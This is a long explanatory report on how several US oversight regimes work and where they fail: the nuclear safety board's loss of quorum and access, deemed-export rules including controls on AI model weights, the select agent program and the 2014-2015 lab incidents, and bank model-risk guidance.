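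The plutonium facility at Los Alamos shows how limited the Board's influence can be. The Board has long argued that such buildings need active confinement, meaning powered systems that keep radioactive material inside after an accident. The Department prefers passive confinement, which may let unfiltered air escape. In October 2025 the Board reported that the Department was putting production upgrades ahead of safety work, and that parts of its safety case rested on assumptions nobody could verify. The facility has to make 30 plutonium pits a year by 2030, so its managers have a strong reason to favor production.

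The Board's presence can matter even when the Department ignores its advice. During the government shutdown that began in October 2025, the Department furloughed most federal staff at its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons programme. According to a letter from DNFSB (2026), this was the first such furlough in recent history. Contractors continued nuclear operations, and the Board kept overseeing them.

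### Down to one member

The Board needs three members for a quorum. It lost its quorum for the first time in October 2023 and regained it in 2024, when Patricia Lee, a former executive at the Savannah River laboratory, joined. President Biden also nominated William White. A Senate committee backed him in September 2024 (Exchange Monitor, *Ex-EM lead approved unanimously by Senate committee for defense board spot*, 2024), but he never took a seat.

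In January 2025 the chair, Joyce Connery, retired, leaving two members. The law gave them a temporary quorum for one year, according to the Alliance for Nuclear Accountability (2025). Acting chairman Thomas Summers had to leave when his term ended in October, and Lee became the only member. The 2020 act that had protected the Board's access also barred members, in most cases, from serving past the end of their terms. Without that rule, Summers might have been able to stay.

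Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to senior staff, as described in DNFSB's *Acting Chairman Thomas A. Summers Concludes Tenure* (2025). The table shows what remains.

| Tool | What it does | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal recommendation | Obliges the Secretary to accept or reject it in writing | Not available |
| Hearing on a safety issue | Puts officials' answers on the public record | Not available |
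| Reporting requirement | Obliges the Department to send a report or briefing by a set date | Available, but the Department has missed several |
| Letters and staff reviews | Point out safety problems | Available, if staff can get the information |
| Report to Congress on refused access | Lists what the Department withheld | Available |

Summers was fairly hopeful when he left. In Exchange Monitor's *Departing DNFSB acting head cautiously optimistic on watchdog's future*, he said the White House supported raising the Board's budget from $42 million to $45 million while other agencies were shrinking. He also understood that officials were vetting two possible members. But the Arms Control Association noted in its material for a November 2026 briefing that the White House had still not nominated the required number of members.

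### Access narrows again in 2026

The Board must tell Congress every six months which of its written requests the Department has refused. In July 2025, DNFSB (2025) reported no refusals. In January 2026, DNFSB (2026) listed delays but no formal refusals. In the July 2026 report, the Board listed eight explicit refusals and called the access problems the most significant in its history.

Some of the refusals followed a memorandum of 10 March 2026 from a senior NNSA official and Greg Sosson, a senior official in the Department's clean-up office. They instructed field managers not to give the Board internal deliberations or draft safety standards. Managers who thought a request might fall outside the Board's authority were to withhold the information and ask headquarters. The memorandum overrides existing orders, including 140.1A, until the Department rewrites them.

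The Department argues that the Board only advises and that the Secretary must keep all decision-making power over the plants. It also argues that the Board's authority covers standards in force but not drafts, and that many buildings at a weapons site are not defence nuclear facilities. The last point is correct, and a request can exceed the Board's remit. But the Department's position on drafts is hard to reconcile with the 2020 amendment, and its passage on weapons omits the sentence that entitles the Board to weapons information.

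Eight refusals are few compared with the more than 3,000 documents that, according to Sosson, the Department typically gives the Board each year, but their content matters more than their number. The Department refused to provide the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex, saying they were for internal use. It also stopped inviting Board staff to planning meetings for hazardous experiments in Nevada, where the Board has no resident inspector.

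Other requests went unanswered. In March, the NNSA paused its help with the Board's review of the Pantex electrical testers while it considered whether the Board had jurisdiction, and four months later it had not decided. The Board was also still waiting for the Secretary's memo on dropping the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle, which the Department had already removed from its reactor orders. In late November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the Board still lacked full access in Nevada.

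Some Department officials argued that they need not answer certain requests because the Board had no quorum. The Board replied that the Department's duty to cooperate does not depend on how many members the Board has, and that it had lawfully delegated the relevant powers to staff.

### Whether a public answer is enough

Supporters of the Board's design think it can do without enforcement powers because the Secretary must answer in public. A Secretary who rejected expert advice and then had an accident would have to explain the refusal. A 2009 Library of Congress report, cited by GAO, attributed the Board's power largely to the eminence of its members. By the Board's own account, the Department cooperated fully for most of three decades. The 2018 dispute also supports this view, since a public hearing and pressure from Congress undid the order though the Board had no power to punish.

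Events since 2025 have shown how much the Board's oversight depends on the executive branch it is supposed to check. The Board needs members to issue a recommendation and access to know what to recommend, but the President chooses the members and the Department controls the access. The Board has also published less. According to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*, it stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports and other technical documents while it worked with the Department on a review of sensitive content.

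Enforcement powers alone would not fill the Board's empty seats, since licensing agencies can lose members too. But if nobody at a licensing agency can approve a new plant, the applicant has to wait, and so has a reason to want the seats filled. If nobody at the Board can issue a recommendation, the weapons plants keep operating and the Department has one less recommendation to answer. Licensing agencies reduce delays by delegating decisions to staff, but delegation would help the Board less because the Department can ignore its staff with little consequence.

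Congress could reduce the Board's dependence on the White House by letting members serve until their successors arrive. It could also require certain changes, such as permanent exemptions from safety rules, to wait until the Board has seen the evidence. Under either reform, the Secretary would still make the final decision. Lee's term ends on 18 October 2027, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 40*, and unless someone joins her before then, the Board could have no members.

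## Export rules on showing controlled technology to employees since 1994

The safety board and the Energy Department argued over which outsiders may look inside a secret weapons plant. American export law similarly restricts which of a company's own employees may see controlled technology. An engineer may need government permission to look at a colleague's drawing, even if it is unclassified, the company sells nothing based on it and nobody is in danger.

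The rule covers "dual-use" technology, which is mainly commercial but also has military uses. If a company releases such technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007) explains that the law does this because people can take knowledge home with them. The report came from the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, a panel of executives, academics and former officials whom the Secretary of Commerce had appointed to review the rule.

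The rule goes back to the Export Administration Act of 1979, when officials feared that the Soviet bloc would use American technology to improve its weapons. It was not prompted by an accident. The Commerce Department's authority now comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to the Committee, no other country in the international export control agreements has such a licensing system. Most allies rely on visas instead.

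### The test, step by step

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the deemed export system under the Export Administration Regulations. A company first checks whether it is sharing source code or technology, which here means know-how. Letting a foreign engineer see a machine is not a deemed export in itself, but explaining how it works may be.

The company then looks for the technology on the Commerce Control List, which covers know-how for developing, producing or using listed items. Commerce treats information as know-how for "use" only if it covers all six of operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing the item, so teaching someone only to operate a listed instrument does not count. In 2004 the department's inspector general wanted any one of the six to be enough. In many of the 311 public comments Commerce received, people warned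 that this would cover routine laboratory work, and in 2006 the department kept the requirement for all six. The Committee pointed out that two people working together could each learn three of the six activities without a licence.

A conversation or a chance to read documents is enough to release controlled technology, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). Boston College's *Key Definitions* adds demonstrations and site visits.

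The company must also establish whether the rule covers the person. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* exclude US citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees. For everyone else, *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* treats sharing the technology as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The company then checks whether exporting the technology to that country requires a licence and whether an exception applies. These rules consider a person's legal status, whereas the programs that screen nuclear weapons staff for reliability judge character and health.

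The State Department's arms-export rules cover technology with a mainly military use, and they count every country where the person is or has been a citizen, or is a permanent resident. The table shows the difference for an engineer working in the United States.

| Engineer | Commerce rules: export to | Arms-export rules: export to |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | China | China |
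| Chinese citizen with British permanent residency | Britain | China and Britain |
| Former Chinese citizen, now British | Britain | China and Britain |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | No deemed export | No deemed export |

### Published work and fundamental research

Commerce's rules exclude some information, including published material, the content of courses listed in a university catalogue and what applicants disclose in patent applications. The exclusion that matters most to universities is for fundamental research. A presidential directive of September 1985 defined this as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The directive distinguished it from proprietary research and industrial development, whose results companies or governments usually restrict.

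The exclusion covers what researchers discover, but know-how about the equipment they use may still need a licence. The Committee also found the definition rather circular, since it leaves open who decides what is ordinarily published. The results do not have to appear in print. The Committee still wanted to keep the exclusion unless the government adopted a simpler one, because researchers had learned to work with it.

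### A chip company hires an engineer

A Chinese citizen finishing a doctorate in circuit design at an American university needs no licence for research that she will publish in a journal. GAO used much the same example in 2002, and noted that a company hiring the student for proprietary research could not rely on this exclusion. Her work at a chip company would therefore come within the rule, even if the subject had not changed.

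The company finds that its designs are on the control list and need a licence for China. It sends Commerce her passport, visa, list of publications and a CV with no gap longer than 30 days, and describes what it wants to show her. It also submits a technology control plan, which explains how it will keep her away from everything else. The plan may cover locked rooms, computer access, staff training and the company's own checks.

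Commerce has nine days to pass the application to other departments, which have 30 days to respond. Defense and State review every case, and the FBI checks its records. In the 2007 fiscal year applications took 40 days on average, not counting time on hold for missing information. The company may not show the employee the designs until the licence arrives.

The licence nearly always has conditions, which can closely define what one employee may know. A sample that Commerce gave the Committee bars access to any technology for circuits whose gates, the parts that switch transistors on and off, are shorter than 13 nanometres. It also bars access to know-how for advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. A designer may learn only as much about manufacturing as she needs to coordinate with the process engineers, and she must certify in writing that she understands the terms. The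 licence lasts two years, and its numerical limits date from 2007.

If a colleague then shows her a design with 10-nanometre gates at a meeting, the company has made an unlicensed export to China. If she gets a green card the following month, the colleague may show her the same design because her immigration status has changed, even though her knowledge and her relatives abroad are the same as before.

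### How many licences, and who checks them

In fiscal year 2001 Commerce approved 822 applications and rejected three, according to GAO. China accounted for 73 per cent of the approvals. From 2002 to 2007 companies and universities submitted between 706 and 1,056 applications a year, and Commerce approved 84 to 92 per cent. It returned most of the rest because they were incomplete or the applicant did not need a licence. When the Committee reported, three companies accounted for 54 per cent of recently processed applications.

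Commerce rejected fewer than 1 per cent of applications, but Defense Department officials told GAO that they would have recommended rejecting many applications if the licences had not carried conditions. The protection therefore depended on companies keeping to the conditions, and Commerce rarely visited them to check. Its officials said that enforcement staff could not tell whether a semiconductor's features were smaller than a licence allowed, or verify what an engineer discussed with colleagues. They said the system relied on companies being honest.

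Little had improved by the time of GAO's *Export Controls* (2011). GAO reported that Commerce set up a program to monitor licence conditions in 2006 and dropped it after 2007, citing its budget and other priorities. Commerce also cut the number of overseas visa applications it screened for possible unlicensed deemed exports, from about 54,000 in 2001 to 150 in 2009. It said that working from leads and intelligence produced better investigations, but gave GAO no documents to support this. From 2004 to 2009 it fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million, an average of roughly $160,000.

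GAO also compared licences with visas and found that over the same six years the government approved about 1.05 million specialty work visas in high-technology fields for people from 13 countries of concern, while licences covered 3,178 people from those countries. Most of these workers may never have needed a licence, so the gap does not necessarily indicate widespread evasion. For one unnamed country GAO counted 818,000 visas and 444 licensed people, and for another 149,000 visas and 2,184 licensed people. The large difference between the two countries probably reflects the rules as well as compliance. The first country may be India, since GAO's 2002 report described a licence exception that let Indian nationals see much of the controlled technology.

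GAO acknowledged that not all the visa holders needed licences and asked Commerce to find out how many did. Its finding that many small and medium-sized companies had not heard of the rule was better supported, since Commerce officials and most of the organisations GAO visited said so. Larger organisations could be confused too. On Commerce's advice, the National Institutes of Health applied for 37 licences. Commerce spent 17 months processing the applications, then told the agency that it no longer needed to apply.

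The government has since made it harder for employers to claim they didn't know the rules. The visa petition form now requires an employer to certify whether it will need an export licence for the person it wants to hire, according to New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export*. The employer still makes that judgement itself.

### Protecting secrets or burdening employers

The Committee concluded that the system no longer served its purpose and should be replaced. In its view, foreign governments could get most of the listed knowledge outside the United States, and the list was so broad that it included police handcuffs and hunting rifles. The system also missed obvious risks, since most export violations of any kind known to the Committee involved US citizens, whom the deemed export rule does not cover.

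The Committee illustrated the trade-off with a hypothetical foreign researcher who is the best candidate to lead a commercial project with possible military uses. If the licence conditions keep the researcher from essential information, the project suffers. If the company hires someone less able, both the company and the military may lose. But if the researcher gets full access and later moves home, they take the knowledge with them.

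The Committee proposed strict controls, or "high walls", around a few technologies of real military importance, while letting staff move more freely within organisations that qualified as trusted. It also wanted officials to consider a person's country of birth, earlier residence and activities, which would have meant judging loyalty more directly. Twelve business organisations questioned whether the recommendations were practical (NFTC (2008)). The regulations still consider only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency.

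Neither side had good evidence of the rule's main effects. GAO had intelligence reports and a few penalties but could not measure how much technology leaked through unlicensed access. The Committee's application counts and testimony do not show how many people companies decided not to hire. About 900 applications a year seems a small burden on American industry as a whole, though it was probably heavier for the three companies that submitted half of them. The clearest finding is that Commerce seldom checked what happened after it issued a licence.

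### Model weights, 2025

On 13 January 2025 Commerce published a rule that added the weights of closed AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations to the control list. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* reported that Commerce did not think any existing model had reached that level. Models whose weights anyone could download were exempt, as were closed models less powerful than the best of these. Exporting covered weights to any country would have required a licence, which Commerce would normally have refused outside a group of favoured countries. The control was based on the amount of computing used in training, so it would have applied even to a model that its developer never released.

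Under the ordinary deemed export rule, giving a Chinese researcher in California access to these weights would have counted as exporting them to China. Commerce made an exclusion so that a developer based in a favoured country, including the United States, needed no licence for its "permanent regular employees", according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Although the rule was strict about weights leaving the company, it largely let the developer decide which of its permanent foreign staff could access them. A short-term visitor might still have needed a licence.

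Companies did not have to comply with most of the AI diffusion rule until 15 May 2025. That month Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and would formally rescind it later (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). Commerce formally rescinded it only on 19 November 2026, in a new rule mainly about remote access to advanced chips. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new rule removed the category for model weights from the control list.

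### What applies now

No published rule now puts model weights as such under export control, but Commerce has restricted particular models by letter. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic that a licence was required before any foreign person, anywhere, could use its new models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its foreign staff, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

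Commerce relied on its powers to set interim controls on emerging technologies and to require a licence where an item might reach a foreign military-intelligence service. Treating access to a model as an export was new, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. On 26 June, a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, certain "trusted partners" and those partners' foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. It never published the letters in the Federal Register, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, so other developers had no official text to consult to learn what had triggered them.

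The ordinary deemed export rule still applies to any listed technology, such as certain chip designs, that an AI company shows its foreign staff. Homeland Security Newswire adds that a model's answers can contain controlled technology. A foreign employee who tests an unreleased model for knowledge of chemical weapons might receive such information, and the company may then need a licence even though the model is not on the list.

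The article recommends that the government publish a framework for vetting foreign staff in sensitive posts. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the first letter directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships could include help with vetting personnel.

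## The Select Agent Program and the 2014 federal laboratory incidents

The officials who regulate the most dangerous pathogens regularly inspect laboratories, whereas the Commerce Department seldom checks on its licences. The pathogen rules began after someone in the United States unlawfully obtained the plague bacterium by mail order in the mid-1990s.

In 1996 Congress told HHS to list the biological agents that could severely threaten public health and to control how laboratories transfer them. The listed pathogens and toxins are called select agents. HHS gave the job to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which also works with select agents in its own laboratories. At first only laboratories that transferred select agents had to register, so a laboratory could keep anthrax without registering if it never sent any out.

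In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores, killing five people and making 17 others ill. According to the Associated Press (2014), the FBI blamed Bruce Ivins, a government scientist, who killed himself. No court tested the case against him. If the FBI was right, a rule about transfers could not have stopped him, because his job already gave him access to the spores.

Congress extended the rules to possession and use in 2002. It also gave the Department of Agriculture (USDA) matching powers over agents that threaten animals and plants, and USDA delegated these to its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). CDC and APHIS jointly run what is now the Federal Select Agent Program. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) describes the program's history and weaknesses.

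### Getting and keeping a registration

CDC and APHIS must review their lists of select agents at least every two years. For human diseases, officials consider how badly an agent harms people, how easily it spreads, and whether treatments or vaccines exist. In March 2017 there were 66 select agents, 13 of them in Tier 1. That category, created in 2012, covers the agents whose misuse could have the worst effects, including anthrax.

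A university that wants to start working with anthrax applies to CDC or APHIS. Either agency may handle the application, because anthrax infects both people and livestock. The university also appoints a responsible official, who must make sure it follows the regulations.

The FBI then does a security risk assessment of each person who will have access, checking for disqualifying factors listed in law, such as a serious criminal conviction or unlawful drug use. For Tier 1 agents, the university must also judge each person's suitability before granting access and keep watching for problems afterward. This is a milder version of the reliability program for nuclear weapons staff.

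The university writes a security plan to prevent theft and unauthorised access, a biosafety plan suited to the agent and the work, and a plan for responding to incidents. It trains its staff and keeps an inventory of stored samples. Inspectors visit before they issue a certificate, which lasts up to three years. The university must amend its registration before adding a person, an agent or a new line of work.

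Inspectors return at least once between renewals, and in 2017 the program decided to make these visits unannounced. They work through checklists, interview staff and examine records. A simple laboratory may take one or two inspectors a day, while a large one can take ten people a couple of weeks.

The responsible official must report any theft, loss or release immediately and file a form within seven days. A release includes an escape from the laboratory's primary containment and a worker's exposure on the job, so the term covers many events that never endanger the public.

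As of July 2026, the newest annual report on CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* page covered 2024. That year the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations, 52 per cent of them for Tier 1 agents, and 8,902 people with active risk assessments. It denied access to 18 people, and its inspectors made 196 visits.

Laboratories reported 273 releases in 2024, more than one per registered organisation, but none led to illness, death or spread outside a laboratory. They reported no thefts and nine losses. One organisation recovered its missing material, and the program attributed the other eight cases to record-keeping errors. The program did not suspend or revoke any registrations.

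### Anthrax that was supposed to be dead

In June 2014 CDC's bioterrorism laboratory in Atlanta was testing whether a type of mass spectrometer could identify anthrax faster than existing methods. The instrument was in a less protected laboratory, so staff had to kill the bacteria first. On 5 June a scientist put samples of eight select agents in acid. After ten minutes the scientist spread a little of each on plates of growth medium to see whether anything was still alive, and left the rest in the acid for 24 hours.

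The plates showed no growth after a day, and staff moved the samples from a level 3 laboratory to level 2 laboratories, where people wear gowns, gloves and eye protection but not respirators. On 13 June a scientist noticed bacteria growing on the anthrax plate. Frieden, then CDC's director, testified in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident* that the agency recommended antibiotics for 81 staff and later decided that only about half could have been exposed.

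Nobody fell ill. The samples that left the level 3 laboratory had spent far longer in acid than those on the plate. CDC's *Report on the potential exposure to anthrax* describes later experiments in which the treatment killed growing anthrax cells but not every spore in a concentrated preparation. Frieden concluded that the chance that anyone had come into contact with live anthrax was very small at most.

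The select agent rules covered the live bacteria, and the scientist treated them in a suitable laboratory. The rules do not cover dead bacteria, however, so the laboratory would stop following them once it believed the treatment had worked. The regulations did not yet require laboratories to validate their methods of killing an agent.

CDC found that no senior scientist had approved a written plan for the study. The staff used an unapproved method and a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have worked. They did not know of published research showing that the method needed further steps. The same laboratory had mistakenly sent out live anthrax in 2006. Frieden admitted that CDC had fixed individual problems over the years without dealing with the pattern they formed.

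APHIS inspectors then spent two weeks investigating. They found that disinfectant had expired, dangerous germs had been carried in Ziploc bags, and some potentially exposed workers had waited five days for a medical examination (Stobbe, 2014, *Second probe details more CDC anthrax lab problems*). These findings added to the serious lapses that CDC's own investigators had already identified.

### A flu sample and a 47-day delay

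CDC had another accident that year, which outsiders discovered. On 17 January 2014 a scientist in its influenza laboratory was growing an H9N2 bird flu virus, which usually causes only mild disease in poultry, and two samples of H5N1, which can kill birds and people. Some H5N1 got into the H9N2 culture.

The safe procedure was to handle the milder virus first, decontaminate the safety cabinet, and then handle the dangerous one. This takes at least 90 minutes. Electronic and written entry records show that the scientist left the suite 51 minutes after last visiting the freezer, and that time included a compulsory shower. The scientist acknowledged rushing to get to a noon meeting. CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) also found that the laboratory had no approved written procedure for this work and that the scientist had kept no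 notes.

In March CDC sent some of the culture by commercial courier to a USDA poultry laboratory in Georgia. The transfer needed prior authorisation because H5N1 is a select agent. Nobody knew that the rule applied, because the team had tested only for H9N2, the virus it expected to find, which is not a select agent. The mistake was discovered when the poultry laboratory infected chickens with the supposedly mild virus and they died.

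| Date in 2014 | Who learned that the culture contained H5N1 |
|---|---|
| 23 May | The leader of the CDC team that had sent it |
| 23 June | The branch chief, and a second CDC team that was still using the culture |
| 2 July | The director of the Influenza Division |
| 9 July | CDC's responsible official, its senior leaders and the Select Agent Program |

The second team learned about the contamination only because its own tests gave odd results and it asked for an explanation. The first team had been planning to send the culture to a children's research hospital but never did.

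The team leader thought no report was necessary because both laboratories had handled the virus under strict containment, so there had been no release. The program's guidance covered the reporting of thefts, losses and releases, but not unauthorised transfers. CDC accepted that the guidance was unclear, but judged that the team leader should have had the common sense to tell a supervisor at once. Some of the culture had also gone to a CDC animal facility that was not registered for select agents.

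The poultry laboratory gave CDC no sign that it planned to report the contamination either, so for more than six weeks the regulator was unaware of an unauthorised transfer that people in two federal departments knew about. CDC's internal select agent office had only four staff for the whole main campus in Atlanta, so it could do little to fix this.

### Smallpox in a storage room

In July 2014, people preparing an FDA laboratory on the NIH campus for a move found decades-old vials of smallpox virus in a storage room. The virus is a Tier 1 agent, and by international agreement only two laboratories, one at CDC and one in Russia, may hold it. GAO reports that no one was infected.

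This time the law clearly covered the material, since anyone who possesses smallpox virus must register. But an organisation can only register what it knows it has, and inspectors check a laboratory's freezers against its own inventory. A vial that was lost from the records long before the program existed would be missing from both the registration and the inventory.

CDC later reviewed more than 8 million samples to look for forgotten select agents. It found some in two of its Atlanta laboratories and its long-term storage facility, including eight vials of the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin. It reported no sign that anyone had been exposed to these agents.

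### Live anthrax in the post, 2004–2015

The largest incident came to light in May 2015. The Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah grew anthrax spores, treated them with gamma radiation to kill them, and supplied them to other laboratories for research. A commercial laboratory in Maryland tested a shipment and found live bacteria, as reported in PBS's *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax*.

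Dugway had shipped live anthrax spores by FedEx and other commercial carriers since 2004. Each vial held one millilitre of liquid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax* (2016). The U.S. Army traced samples from 17 production lots to 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. Thirty-one workers took antibiotics, but nobody became ill.

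Live anthrax may be sent only to a registered laboratory, with prior authorisation. Dugway did not apply for authorisation because it believed the spores were dead, the same kind of mistake CDC had made a year earlier. Dugway made this error routinely. When the Pentagon tested the laboratory's stock, more than half the batches contained live anthrax, according to U.S. Forces Korea's *Work Vows DoD's Live Anthrax Incident 'Will Never Happen Again'* (2015).

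Dugway tested its spores after irradiating them, but a test of this kind can easily miss a few survivors. Suppose ten live spores remain in a batch and a technician tests one-twentieth of it. Each spore has a 95 per cent chance of being in the untested part, so the test misses all ten about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). The receiving laboratory might then grow the survivors.

A Pentagon review could not identify a single cause. Staff seemed to have followed their protocols, but Inside Defense reported that the protocols were deficient in radiation dosing, viability testing and contamination prevention. Army investigators later accused a former head of the site of playing down earlier incidents that should have prompted improvements. The two findings are compatible, since managers who ignore warnings leave bad protocols in place.

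An inspection that checked only whether Dugway's staff followed their procedures would have found little wrong. GAO's experts criticized the Select Agent Program for putting too little emphasis on whether procedures were safe and effective, and some thought this might have contributed to the accidents of 2014 and 2015. The program replied that laboratories were responsible for validating their procedures.

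In January 2017 the program issued revised regulations with new requirements for validating the methods that laboratories use to kill select agents, which address the mistake that both CDC and Dugway made. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) reported that the Pentagon had also made progress on the 35 recommendations from the Army's investigation but still needed to manage its program better.

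### Federal agencies inspecting their own laboratories

CDC and APHIS both enforce the select agent rules and run laboratories that must follow them. In a 2012 memorandum they agreed that APHIS would lead inspections of CDC's laboratories, which is why APHIS investigated the 2014 anthrax incident. They amended the memorandum in March 2015 so that CDC would lead inspections of every USDA laboratory. APHIS nevertheless led at least three such inspections that year, including one of a laboratory it owned. Its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the amendment.

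The swap was also incomplete. CDC inspectors still took part in inspections of CDC laboratories because they knew more about human pathogens, and some APHIS inspectors told GAO that they relied on this expertise.

GAO had criticised the program's enforcement in a 2016 report, also called *High-Containment Laboratories*. The program referred several laboratories for further investigation after they failed to kill an agent completely, but it did not refer two such incidents at HHS in 2014. GAO blamed the lack of consistent written criteria and did not accuse anyone of favouritism. Two cases are not many, and a program without criteria will be inconsistent anyway. But CDC is part of HHS, and clear criteria would have made it easier to rule out a conflict of interest.

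Officials saw advantages in keeping the program inside the two agencies. Inspectors can consult scientists who know unfamiliar equipment, and the program can draw on extra money and staff. CDC officials said that being in an emergency-response office had helped them act quickly on Dugway. Most of the agencies' own laboratories are also in different divisions from the inspectors, with a separate chain of command.

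GAO concluded in 2017 that the program did not fully meet any of five tests of effective oversight: independence, ability to perform reviews, technical expertise, transparency and enforcement authority. Besides conflicts of interest, it criticised the program for not identifying which laboratory activities were most dangerous. APHIS was so short of staff that it had a security specialist inspecting ventilation systems. The program also withheld details of violations from other laboratories, mainly for security reasons, so they could not easily learn from one another's accidents.

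GAO made 11 recommendations and now lists all of them as implemented. Since December 2017, a joint procedure has required APHIS to lead inspections of CDC's laboratories and CDC to lead inspections of APHIS's. The two directors check the assignments before and after each visit. An outside reviewer examined the program's independence in 2019 and made eight recommendations. The program now uses risk scores, based on a laboratory's size, agents and past violations, to decide where to focus inspections.

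The 2015 rule required CDC to inspect every USDA laboratory, but the new procedure requires this only for laboratories belonging to APHIS. In November 2015, for example, APHIS broke the earlier rule by leading an inspection of a laboratory owned by the Agricultural Research Service, another part of USDA. The new procedure would allow that inspection. CDC may likewise inspect laboratories belonging to NIH. CDC officials saw no conflict of interest in this, but the two agencies report to the same Secretary.

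In Great Britain, an independent health and safety agency regulates work with laboratory pathogens. British and Canadian regulators cover all potentially hazardous pathogens in laboratories, whereas the American program covers only those on its list. Under similar rules, the H9N2 culture would have been regulated from the start, though someone would still have had to test it for contamination.

### What the rules protect against, and what they cost

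Laboratories in the program reported no thefts between 2003, when reporting became compulsory, and GAO's review in 2017, and none in 2024. But some experts doubted that inspectors would know about a theft. A thief could take a few microbes from a vial, leave the vial in place and grow more elsewhere, so counting vials gives much less assurance than weighing plutonium would.

Inspectors spent a lot of time on inventories. Some laboratories complained that inspectors checked whether the "Rob" in one record was the "Robert" in another. APHIS officials replied that Congress had created the program for security, and that checking a lock is much easier than checking whether people work safely. Yet the accidents of 2014 and 2015 all involved failures of safety or record-keeping, not theft.

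The rules have probably also made laboratories safer, because registered laboratories must train staff, plan for accidents and report exposures. They also gave outsiders the power to investigate. No one knows how many accidents the rules have prevented. Comparing accidents before and after 2002 would not answer this, because laboratories did not have to report most accidents in the earlier period and the number of high-containment laboratories grew after 2001.

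The evidence that the rules slow research is more direct, but it consists mostly of individual complaints. One laboratory told GAO that it lost a grant because the program took more than a year to approve an amendment to its registration. Others said that simple changes, such as adding a staff member, took weeks or months. The 18 laboratories GAO spoke to were not a representative sample.

In the 2010 order that led to Tier 1, reproduced by CustomsMobile, the president also warned that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage legitimate research, and he told officials to consider shortening the list. The number of registered organisations fell by about a sixth, from 276 at the end of 2016 to 230 in 2024. Some may have left because they found the rules too burdensome, but others may have finished their projects or merged their registrations.

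Some of the delay came from a shortage of inspectors rather than from the rules. In 2016, 27 per cent of CDC's inspection reports missed the target of 30 business days, and one took 224. Late reports also put safety at risk, because a laboratory may wait for the report before fixing a fault. The program says it now passes on serious findings immediately. By 2025, after both agencies had hired more staff, the Federal Select Agent Program issued 88 per cent of its reports on time.

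## Model governance inside banks since 2011

Since 2011, American bank supervisors have asked banks to have people who did not build a mathematical model check it, even if the bank built it only for its own use. Laboratories that kill select agents so that others can work with them must now similarly show that their method works.

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate what their investments are worth and how much money they could lose. A faulty model hurts the bank first, but large enough losses can also hurt depositors, and taxpayers may have to rescue the bank. The riskier a bank's assets, the more capital it must hold as a cushion against losses. Some banks measure that risk with their own models, which gives them a reason to prefer models that understate it.

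In 2000 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued advice that concentrated on validating models. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, extended this advice to a model's whole life in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Bankers know the guidance as SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter.

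SR 11-7 was guidance, not a regulation. A bank could normally start using a model without outside approval, and examiners could later review how it managed its models. But a bank needed the OCC's written approval, in substance a licence, before it used its own model to calculate its required capital for market risk.

### Building and checking a model

The guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be expert opinions, but the output had to be quantitative. A method that estimates how likely a small business is to default on a loan fits the definition, while a loan officer's written impression of the owner does not.

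A model can cause harm if it contains an error, such as a wrong formula or unsuitable data, or if people use a sound model for something it was not designed to do. For example, a bank might apply its small-business model to large companies, or keep using it after a recession has changed how borrowers behave. Misuse can be harder to notice than an error because the model itself has not changed.

The builders were supposed to state the model's purpose first, then record the theory behind it and the reasons for choosing the data, and test the model with extreme inputs to find where it stopped working. The records had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it worked and its limits.

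Validation came next, normally before the bank first used the model. Validators were supposed to be people who had not built the model, would not use it, and had no stake in the result. If the builders did some of the validation, an independent person had to review it critically. Validators checked whether the design made sense, whether the bank was running the model as intended, and whether the model's estimates matched what happened. If a model predicted that 5 per cent of a group of borrowers would default and 12 per cent did, the validators had to find out why. If they found serious faults, the bank was supposed to stop using the model, or use it only within tight limits, until the faults were fixed.

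The bank continued to monitor each model while it was in use. It was to review every model at least once a year, although the review could simply confirm that the earlier validation still held. The bank also tracked how often staff overrode the model. If loan officers regularly rejected its estimates and turned out to be right, the model probably needed rebuilding.

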